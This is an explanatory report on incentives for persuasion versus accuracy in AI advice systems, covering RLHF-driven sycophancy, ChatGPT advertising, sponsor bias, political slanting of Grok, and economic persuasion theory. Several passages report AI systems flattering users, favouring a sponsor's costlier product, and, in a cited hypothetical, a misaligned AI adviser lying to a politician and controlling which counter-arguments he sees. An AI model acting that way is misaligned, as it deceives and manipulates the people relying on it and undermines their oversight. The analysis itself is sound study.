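# Persuasion and accuracy in competing AI advice systems

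## What AI advice systems are and why persuasion can pay better than accuracy

An AI advice system is a chatbot, forecasting tool or recommender that tells a person what is true, what is likely or what to choose. Its provider is the organisation that builds or deploys it and decides what it learns to do. People use these systems to choose phones and pensions, form opinions about candidates and predict house prices. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, and practical guidance and information-seeking are among its leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Providers compete for users and can earn more from persuasive answers than from accurate ones.

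In *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, Jenkin, writing for the British consumer organisation Which?, asked the free version of ChatGPT "What's the best savings rate?" on 10 March 2026 and checked its replies against market data. The chatbot gave the top rate on an instant-access account as 4% to 4.5%, when the best on the market was 5%. It then suggested two accounts for a lump sum of £25,000, one from Chase and one from Marcus by Goldman Sachs, and said both paid 4.5%. Marcus paid 3.75%. Chase did pay 4.5%, but half of that was a temporary bonus, and the chatbot didn't mention that the rate would drop to 2.25% when the bonus ended.

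Four parties can have something at stake in an answer like this:

- The user gains interest. On £25,000 the difference between 4.5% and 3.75% comes to £187.50 over a year.
- The provider gains a satisfied user who comes back, and perhaps subscribes, whether or not the figure was right.
- A sponsor, such as a bank that pays for each new account, gains a deposit. The deposit is worth as much to the bank if a better account was available elsewhere.
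- A rival provider gains the user if the first chatbot disappoints. The user might discover the true Marcus rate, or might simply find the rival's chatbot surer or friendlier.

Nothing suggests that anyone paid for the mistakes in this case. Jenkin blames out-of-date web pages, and OpenAI replied that users should switch on the search tool. Ordinary errors are common. When Which? put 15 money questions to five chatbots in 2026, they scored between 58% and 67% for accuracy, though Google objected that 15 questions are too few to judge by. Human advisers have mixed interests too. The page with Jenkin's test says that Which? may earn commission when readers click through to a retailer and buy.

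### The basic terms

Accuracy is how close a claim, or the belief it creates, is to the truth. The belief needs separate attention because a true claim can still mislead. "Chase pays 4.5%" was true at the time, but a saver who read it could expect the rate to stay at 4.5% permanently.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated chatbot gives a hundred savings rates with 70% confidence in each, about seventy should be correct. A system can be wrong fairly often and still be well calibrated, and users can still rely on its stated confidence to decide when to check an answer.

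The persuasion effect of advice is the change it causes in a belief or choice, measured against people who did not receive it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, read either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, and then revised their choice. Those who revised typically made about half of the recommended change. The advice changed how much risk people took even when it did not make their risk-taking more efficient. Participants also made changes unrelated to the advice, and some people will adjust a portfolio whenever they get a second chance. This is one reason to include a no-advice control group, which makes the same decision without consulting the AI.

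Approval training means training a model to produce the answers that users, raters or audiences prefer. A provider does this when it uses thumbs-up clicks on savings answers to train its chatbot. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter the user or move its answers towards what the user already believes or wants. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, asked ChatGPT how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a tax-free British savings account, and the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT gave investment advice without correcting the figure. This looks like sycophancy, but it could be ignorance, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) does not count errors that a model would make without a hint from the user. ChatGPT used the correct £20,000 when Jenkin asked without suggesting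 a figure, so the wrong number in Laughlin's question may have caused the error. However, the two journalists ran separate tests and may have used different versions of ChatGPT.

### How ratings become behaviour

Approval training usually starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and imitate good example answers.

1. The model writes two answers to the same message, and a person picks the better one. Suppose the message is "I think Marcus has the best rate". One answer agrees and the other corrects the user.
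2. The developer uses many thousands of such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its score must be about 0.41 higher.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the chatbot near its starting point. In the ideal case each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β stands for how hard the developer pushes.

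The last step can amplify a mild preference. If the chatbot began by agreeing half the time, it would agree 60% of the time with β at 1, just as the raters did, and about 88% of the time with β at 5. This can happen even though nobody in the process asked for a false answer and most of the raters may not have felt strongly either way.

The same arithmetic can also favour accurate replies. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Their theory also predicts almost no change where the starting model rarely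 endorses the error, because there are then few endorsing replies to amplify.

Raters favour agreement less strongly than is usually claimed, and how strongly they favour it depends a good deal on who they are and what the question is about. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. They counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers in one collection, 8.6 among visitors to the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 among annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. A worrying exception was false claims about morals or personal relationships,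 where the Chatbot Arena margin was 23.4 points, although the five-country annotators leaned slightly the other way.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, then began to withdraw it three days later. The company believes the new signal helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it had changed several things at once and calls this an early assessment.

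Training AI models for approval can also reward them for sounding sure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research in which reward models often favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that includes approval training. On 22,267 factual queries, the models made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors before post-training and many more afterwards. In one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from under 2 percentage points to about 26.

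Approval is only one possible cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point to how developers grade their models. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that post-training can hurt calibration even while accuracy improves. A saver who uses a newer chatbot may therefore get better rates on average but less warning about the bad ones.

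### Three incentives

A provider can gain from persuasion because it wants the user to choose its system again, because a sponsor wants to sell something, or because the provider's owner wants to promote a cause. These motives bias advice about savings in different directions, though people often group them together as manipulation.

A company that wants users to return is drawn towards having its chatbot tell each user what they hope to hear. The chatbot tells a saver who already banks with Marcus that Marcus is a sound choice, and tells a saver who prefers Chase the same about Chase. Both may be satisfied. Accuracy helps keep users when bad advice would quickly disappoint them. For example, a saver opens the Marcus website, is disappointed to see 3.75%, and tries another chatbot next time.

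Sponsorship pushes the answers all users get towards the same product, whatever they believed beforehand. The chatbot can do this without quoting a false rate, by naming the sponsor's account first, giving the rate with the bonus included and leaving out the date when the bonus ends. Models will follow instructions to favour a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much more than half the time, when their instructions encouraged the choice but did not require it. However, a bank that offers the best rate loses nothing from an honest comparison, and even a bank with a poor rate may lose by deceiving customers if they complain to a regulator or withdraw their money.

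An owner's cause may be unrelated to the product. Which? mentions a coming cut to the annual ISA allowance. A chatbot owner who opposes the cut could have the chatbot give correct savings rates but end each answer with a remark about politicians who punish thrift. An owner who supports the cut could have the chatbot play down cash savings and promote shares. Neither owner needs a sponsor, and either might accept losing some users. Accuracy still matters to such owners, because opponents will look for false claims and publicise them, and because a chatbot that gets the rates right is more credible when it turns to politics.

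An AI system is penalised for an error only if somebody finds it. A saver can check a savings rate in a minute, but the end of a bonus shows up months later, and a mistake about deposit protection may never come to light unless the bank fails. ChatGPT made such a mistake when it gave the protection limit as £85,000, although the limit had risen to £120,000 in December 2025. Jenkin asked again and got the same answer. ChatGPT gave the right figure only when asked for its source, and a saver who did not already know the answer would have had little reason to ask. Claims about what a tax change will do to the country are even harder to check. The penalty for inaccuracy is therefore likely to be heaviest on small, checkable facts and lightest on some of the advice that matters most.

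The incentives can also conflict within one company. Recommending a sponsor's 3.75% account earns the provider a fee today but may drive a user away next month. Whether the provider recommends it will depend on the size of the fee, how many users notice, and whether they have a better service to switch to.

### Where the worry came from

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay labelled "speculation", set out an early version of the concern. It covers recommendation feeds, chatbots, software that tests political messages and programs that coach a person through an argument. Such tools could learn from millions of conversations, which no human propagandist can do, and even small improvements in them would be valuable. But Kokotajlo expected progress to be slow and defences to improve alongside it, so that collective judgement would worsen gradually and stay well short of mass delusion.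 Kokotajlo considered even this serious, because a society that reasons somewhat worse will be slower to notice its other problems.

The essay also considers the hope that truth will prevail once every side has equally good tools. It rates this as possible but unlikely, mainly because the internet did not seem to have that effect, though this is only an impression. The tools have since improved a lot. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems out-argued expert humans on policy questions and charitable giving.

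A 2026 forum essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, emphasizes trust more than clever argument. In its example, a politician has an AI adviser that surpasses people at all remote work and has aims of its own. The adviser has been right, often surprisingly so, and ignoring it has gone badly. One day it falsely reports that a long-serving human aide is disloyal. The politician has good reason to believe this, and most of the memos and messages that seem to confirm it have also passed through AI systems. The essay argues that the politician would probably not learn the truth, because the adviser also influences which counter-arguments the politician sees. A competing AI might expose the lie if it could detect it and the politician listened.

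One objection is that governments have always relied on biased experts, and democracies have survived them. But a human expert advises a few people and leaves them to do most of the thinking, whereas an AI system can reach the politician, the staff and the voters at once. How much this difference matters depends on how far people hand over their judgement, which the essay assumes more than it shows. The scenario goes well beyond current commercial chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to an ordinary provider that wants to promote a cause. If trust comes from being right, such a provider should want its system to be accurate on nearly everything and slanted on a handful of questions, and the slant would hardly lower its average accuracy score.

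### The kinds of evidence

Economists can use theory to work out what competing advisers would do under stated assumptions about their motives and audience, but theory alone can't show whether real providers and users fit those assumptions. In tests on models, like the one with the sponsored flights, researchers can vary a single instruction across thousands of conversations and record exactly how the models respond, but these tests don't include real customers who might refuse to buy.

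Controlled experiments study real people, and random assignment lets researchers measure persuasion, though usually over a short period and in a task the researchers chose. Company records cover real use on a larger scale than any experiment can. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a million conversations with the company's chatbot. About 6% sought personal guidance, 11% of those concerned personal finance, and an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. Anthropic adds that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Field studies of recommendation feeds and of voters come closer to answering these questions, but people who choose to consult a chatbot before an election may differ from those who don't in unrecorded ways.

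## Who supplies AI advice and who pays for it

OpenAI earns money mainly from consumer subscriptions, business contracts, fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists shopping as a source of revenue. It reports that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion in 2025, before the first ad appeared. Other providers combine the same sources in different proportions.

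A subscriber pays the same for three questions a month as for three hundred, and every answer uses the provider's computing power. Providers therefore benefit from renewals rather than long conversations. This gives them a reason to be accurate to the extent that subscribers can recognise accuracy, but also to flatter subscribers as far as they enjoy it.

Under a business contract, the buyer may not be the person who takes the advice. A law firm that buys a chatbot for its own lawyers wants correct answers because mistakes hurt the firm. A bank that puts a chatbot on its savings page for customers has little reason to want it to mention a better rate elsewhere. Developers usually pay by the amount of text, so a longer answer earns the provider more, at least until the developer notices the padding and switches to a cheaper model.

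A shopping commission pays out only when somebody buys. At 5%, an $800 phone earns the provider $40 and a $400 phone earns $20, while advice to keep the old phone earns nothing. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each sale and said the fee did not influence which products appeared. However, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout.

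Advertisers pay for attention, clicks or sales, depending on the contract. ChatGPT's advertising business is new, large and unusually well documented.

### ChatGPT starts selling ads

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called ads a "last resort" and liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew advertisers weren't influencing the answers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. The company's finances may explain why he changed his mind about ads. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) reports that internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

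OpenAI announced plans to show ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and showed the first ones in the United States on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US, see ads. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

In May OpenAI opened a tool that lets small businesses buy ads without an agency. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gave the company's goals as $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. By 31 August ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. The 2026 goal looks distant. Even if ads had earned at that rate since ads launched, they would have brought in about $560 million by the end of August, and meeting the goal would require nearly six times that rate for the last four months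 of the year.

The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that ChatGPT has more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. ChatGPT ads now run in 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

### How the system picks an ad

Some conversations never carry ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for users, excludes temporary chats, accounts that appear to belong to under-18s, and conversations about sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics. It also rules out political advertising altogether. For the remaining conversations, EconoTimes describes the following process:

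1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then looks up ads that lie near the conversation.
2. A language model reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Checks on each candidate cover eligibility, relevance and how likely people are to engage with it. Filters remove duplicates and ads that break the rules, miss the advertiser's chosen audience or have no budget left.
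4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price. The language model has no say in either.
5. A final check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. The winning ad appears below the reply with a label, under a neutral introduction that another model writes.

Advertisers write a "context hint" describing the conversations in which they want to appear; they can't buy a particular keyword. The hint can be up to 280 characters long, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), an online marketing guide.

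OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, written for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" without giving a formula. In the textbook version, an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose a saver asks about instant-access accounts. Bank A bids $5 a click and has a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 2.0. Bank B bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.9, for a score of 2.7. Bank B wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22 a click.

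The weighting stops a rich advertiser from simply buying its way into unrelated conversations, but it does not select for the best deal. Interest rates affect the auction only if they change how relevant the ad seems or how many people click, so an account paying 3.75% can beat one paying 5%. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun to accept some health and finance advertisers, so banks may now be able to take part. Southern counted four changes to the advertising rules since March.

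### What the separation rules out and what it leaves

OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers, and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter those answers. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad below its reply, but a user can share the ad and ask about it. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not conversations.

If all this works as described, a bank can't pay ChatGPT to name its account first. The arrangement also differs from the tests in which models recommended an expensive sponsored flight, because the researchers in those tests put the sponsor's wishes into the model's instructions. But outsiders can't easily confirm that the arrangement works as described. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an early 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, mentions widespread speculation among users who thought they had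 already seen paid placements in ChatGPT's answers, though OpenAI had only just announced its plans.

ChatGPT's answers can still affect which ads OpenAI can sell, even when no advertiser has influenced the answers. The ad system uses the current conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, and may also use past chats if the user allows personalised ads. If ChatGPT suggests a fixed-rate account to someone who asked about saving in general, ads for fixed-rate accounts become more relevant.

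The same company also decides how to train the model that answers. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust ahead of revenue. These promises matter because each extra reply creates another place for an ad. But a developer could keep the promise about time and still lengthen conversations by accident, for example by training on ratings from users who like a friendly follow-up question.

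The strength of this pressure depends on what advertisers pay for. At first they paid for views, which rewarded OpenAI for extra replies. By August, most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at outcomes such as sales. These campaigns reward OpenAI for reaching people when they are ready to buy, so a long conversation that never gets near a purchase earns it little.

Topics also differ in their value to advertisers. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported on data from American desktop users. OpenAI excludes ads from sensitive topics, so a conversation about depression should carry none. OpenAI would therefore gain if ChatGPT responded to a complaint about a miserable week by suggesting a new game or a weekend away. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT does this, and the exclusion has a benefit, since OpenAI earns no advertising money by prolonging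 an argument about politics. Still, preventing advertisers from influencing answers cannot stop a provider from steering conversations towards profitable subjects itself.

Newer formats further blur the separation between ChatGPT's answers and advertising. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents that a business sponsors and that people can talk to after clicking an ad. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes one such agent answering questions, recommending products and collecting sales leads. ChatGPT's own answer stays independent, but the user moves from ChatGPT to a sales agent within the same app and the same style of conversation. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* reports a claim by Smartly, an advertising technology firm, that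 a similar format sells five times more than Meta's basic ads, though Smartly sells the format.

### Advertisers get little for their money so far

The best evidence on returns comes from a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, described in detail in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026). The researchers had sales records from 1,898 online shops and nearly 10 billion visits over 60 weeks. In American traffic, visits from ChatGPT ads brought in $0.89 of revenue on average, compared with $2.45 for visits from Google search ads.

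A click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on search ads. The largest account with publicly known prices paid $1.72 per click. At that price, a shop with average revenue per visit would spend almost twice as much on clicks as it took in from them, before paying for the goods. One account may not represent 100,000 advertisers, and revenue per visit does not measure how much an ad persuades people, because some visitors would have bought anyway and others may buy later. These problems also affect search ads, though perhaps not equally.

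OpenAI gives a more favorable example of an online retailer that earned three times its ad spending over 28 days, though a company that sells advertising naturally picks its successes. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* that most advertisers in the data had no sales from ChatGPT ad visits. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) found that many agencies were disappointed. OpenAI also can't fill all its ad space by itself and has signed deals with two advertising technology firms to sell unused slots, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

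Kaiser and Schulze also asked whether ads damaged ChatGPT itself. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, and the European Union had none until two days after the data ended, so the EU could serve as a control group. After ads arrived, the number of visitors ChatGPT sent to shops through unpaid links fell by an estimated 6% to 8% relative to the EU. Those who still came bought as often as before. People may have trusted ChatGPT's suggestions less, or some may just have clicked the ad instead of the link. In March OpenAI said it had seen no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures.

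Weak ad returns increase the pressure on OpenAI. Ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, by the researchers' estimate, while answering that user's questions costs about $5. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply revenue of about $40 per free user. Better matching of ads to users' questions could close some of the gap, since MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) suggests there is plenty of room for improvement. Putting ads inside the answers would be another way to raise the value of a click, but Rijo points out that ChatGPT could lose its users' trust as a result.

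### What the other providers have promised

In February 2026 Anthropic made the clearest promise to avoid advertising, saying that it would keep Claude free of ads and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers or place products in them. It had also mocked chatbot ads in Super Bowl commercials. AIChief reported that Altman called the company "dishonest", said its expensive product served "rich people", and claimed that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than Americans used Claude. Claude also has a free version, but the argument has some merit, because a provider that depends on subscriptions and business contracts has less reason to serve people who will never pay.

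Google gets most of its revenue from advertising. It shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, and in AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. *LLM Ads Explained* reports that Google draws these ads from campaigns that advertisers already run, as Microsoft does for its Copilot chatbot. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were no plans at the time for ads in Google's separate Gemini app.

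Meta can profit from its chatbot, Meta AI, without putting ads in it. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell the chatbot to choose which ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries, with exceptions for subjects such as health, religion and politics. This rewards Meta for making a chatbot that people confide in. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its chatbot, Grok. The search company Perplexity tried ads in 2024 and later dropped them.

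These policies are hard to rank because they are promises on web pages, which companies can easily revise. Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI, and the company turned to it within two years.

### Owners, parties and governments

Political pressure on chatbots comes more from owners and governments than from advertisers. The best-documented cases involve Grok. In February 2025 users discovered that its instructions included a line to ignore sources that claimed Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said an employee had added the line without asking. In May Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. The company again blamed an unauthorised change, and started publishing Grok's instructions.

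Musk's own role was more visible that July. A user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and some answers on social issues to the left.

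This kind of control is easy to apply but imprecise. In the same month, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI blamed instructions that encouraged it to offend politically correct people. Journalists and users caught all these changes because they were crude and Grok answers in public. A slight slant that was introduced during training and affected only a few questions would be much harder to find.

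Some chatbots are partisan by design. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, offers one called Arya. Leaked instructions from 2024 show that Gab told it to believe that the 2020 election was rigged. Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, added an AI search tool in 2025 that ran on Perplexity's technology but favoured conservative news sources. Users of such products may learn little that they didn't already believe, but they presumably know where the owner's interest lies.

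Governments can pressure AI developers through what they buy. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favour. The order applies only to federal purchases, so companies can still sell other models to the public. But few developers will want to train separate models for the government and the public, so the government's idea of neutrality may also shape the models that ordinary users get. Supporters see the order as protection against developers' politics. Critics say the government introduces its own slant when it decides what counts as neutral.

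OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements of political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions with different political slants, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies showed signs of bias. A month later Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as an argument for a policy and an argument against it, and had Claude judge whether the two replies were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

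A company that designs its own test and grades it with its own model could easily miss biases it shares with that model. Anthropic did, however, rank two rivals above its own product and release the test for others to use. The larger problem is that the test measures even-handedness rather than accuracy, so a chatbot that defends a true claim and a false one equally well would get full marks. Independent audits can directly check whether what chatbots tell voters is accurate.

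### Selling forecasts

Most people who want an AI forecast probably ask a general chatbot, and nobody pays separately for the answer. A few companies sell forecasts, and they tend to advertise their accuracy through competitions in which outsiders choose the questions and score the forecasts. Mantic, a British start-up, drew attention in 2025 when its system finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. Such a ranking is better evidence than a testimonial, but it covers only one season and one set of questions, and a company that does badly need not mention its result.

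AI companies also have ties to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens. If a contract costs 70 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 70%. X made the prediction market Polymarket an official partner in June 2025 and planned to combine Polymarket's prices with commentary from Grok. Google announced in November 2025 that its finance pages would show prices from Polymarket and its rival Kalshi.

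Market prices are a useful check on a chatbot's forecasts. But an exchange that charges trading fees earns them whoever turns out to be right, and a confident forecast that disagrees with the market gives people a reason to trade. If the exchange pays the chatbot's provider for sending it customers, the provider also gains from that disagreement. A subscriber who buys forecasts to make business decisions, by contrast, wants to be told when the market price is about right.

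### Legal limits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed choice, leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It would probably not cover a chatbot that talks a saver into a slightly worse account. The EU's older consumer law is more useful here, because it forbids companies from presenting paid promotion as editorial content or hiding payments for a higher place in search results.

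In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The commission has long treated disguised advertising as deceptive, and it treats broken promises to consumers the same way. It could therefore act against OpenAI if the company's statement that ads do not influence answers proved false. Proving that would require company records or training data that users cannot see.

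Neither law does much to stop owners from slanting a chatbot toward their politics. Section 5 concerns commerce, and the First Amendment may well protect a slanted chatbot as it protects a newspaper's editorial line. American courts have not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as speech.

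## Theory: when competition between biased advisers informs people and when it does not

The law leaves providers plenty of room to slant advice, so users depend partly on competition. A user who distrusts one adviser can ask another, and the fear of losing users may keep both honest. Economists have studied whether this kind of competition works for about forty years, mostly among sellers, lobbyists and lawyers, and a few researchers have recently extended this work to AI. In their models, the number of advisers matters less than how their interests differ and what each can reveal.

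### One biased adviser

Suppose a shop's chatbot advises people whether to buy a phone. The phone is good for 30% of them, and the chatbot can work out which ones from their answers. People want the phone only if the chance that it is good for them is at least 50%. The shop wants to sell to everyone.

If the chatbot recommended the phone to everybody, its recommendation would carry no information, and nobody would buy. If it recommended the phone only to people it suits, 30% would buy. The shop can double that with a lenient rule:

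1. Out of every 1,000 people, the chatbot recommends the phone to all 300 for whom it is good.
2. It also recommends the phone to 300 of the other 700, chosen at random.
3. Anyone who gets a recommendation knows the rule and works out that the chance is 300 in 600, which is just enough to buy.

The shop now sells to 60% of people without the chatbot saying anything false. "Recommended" means only that a person passed a check, and everyone knows how lenient the check is. This is Bayesian persuasion, in which an informed party commits in advance to what it will reveal and the listener, who knows the policy, updates correctly. No other rule would sell more phones, because correct beliefs must average to the 30% people started with and every sale needs a belief of at least 50%, which limits sales to 30/50, or 60%.

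Buyers as a group do no better than if the chatbot didn't exist. If a good phone is worth 1 to its owner and a bad one is worth -1, the 300 gains and 300 losses cancel. Honest advice would have left buyers better off by 300 in total.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this to an AI adviser that knows many yes-or-no facts. The user wants to judge as many as possible correctly, while the adviser wants the user to answer "yes" as often as possible. When the facts are independent, the advice doesn't change how often the user is right. Similarly, in the phone example, someone who follows the chatbot is right 70% of the time, the same as someone who ignores it and assumes that the phone is bad. When the facts are related, the adviser may be unable to obscure each one separately, so the user learns something. Yachbes and Tardos proved that even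 then the advice closes at most half the gap between the user's unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy, so a user who would be right 70% of the time alone could reach 85% at best.

### A second adviser with opposite interests

The shop's lenient rule stops working if there is a second chatbot that can reveal just as much about the phone and whose owner gains whenever people don't buy it. People who get the shop's recommendation believe there is a 50% chance that the phone is good. The second chatbot can run a further check that proves the phone good to about 2% of them and lowers the rest to 49%, so nearly all of them decide not to buy it. The shop then gains by revealing more to win some of them back. While people are uncertain, the shop benefits from telling them more if they are leaning against the phone, and its opponent benefits if they are leaning towards it, so this stops only once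 people know the truth.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advisers who can hide evidence but not fake it. One of their findings, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise it in *Competition in Persuasion*, is that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a shrewd and well-informed listener may not need competition, because they can treat an adviser's silence as a sign of bad news. Competition is not generally enough for listeners who are naive or poorly informed, though they add that strongly opposed interests can reduce how much a listener needs to know.

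That exception is important for AI advice because many people consult a chatbot when they know little about a subject. Directly opposed advisers are also fairly rare in shopping. A rival of the phone shop usually wants to sell a different phone and has no particular interest in persuading people not to buy a phone at all.

### Why two sellers may both keep quiet

Gentzkow and Kamenica show how competition between ordinary rivals can fail to inform people. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient, independently of the other drug. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company either reveals which patients its drug works for or reveals nothing. The table gives the share of all patients who buy from each company.

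| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Whatever company 2 does, company 1 sells more by keeping quiet (25% against 20%, or 40% against 34%). A company that reveals its results loses the patients who learn that its drug won't work for them, and those of them who always buy something go to its rival. Company 2 is in the same position, so both keep quiet. This is an equilibrium because neither company can gain by changing its policy alone. Only 10% of patients end up with a drug that works, compared with 36% if both companies revealed their results. If the companies colluded to maximise total sales, they would reveal everything, so here competition leaves patients worse informed than a cartel would.

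The outcome changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each then gains by exposing the other's failures, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved more generally that competition is guaranteed to reveal at least as much as collusion, whatever the advisers want, only if each adviser alone could reveal anything that all of them could reveal together. General chatbots nearly meet this condition for public facts, since any of them can look up any bank's savings rate, but not for facts that only one company knows, such as how it trained its model.

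Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that disclosure costs nothing, that advisers act simultaneously and that nobody can hide a rival's information among useless messages. The last assumption fits AI systems poorly, because they can produce pages of plausible text at almost no cost. If advisers take turns, each may stay silent for fear of prompting the other to say more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing evidence is expensive, advisers have less reason to do so if others are disclosing theirs, and a listener can end up worse off with more advisers.

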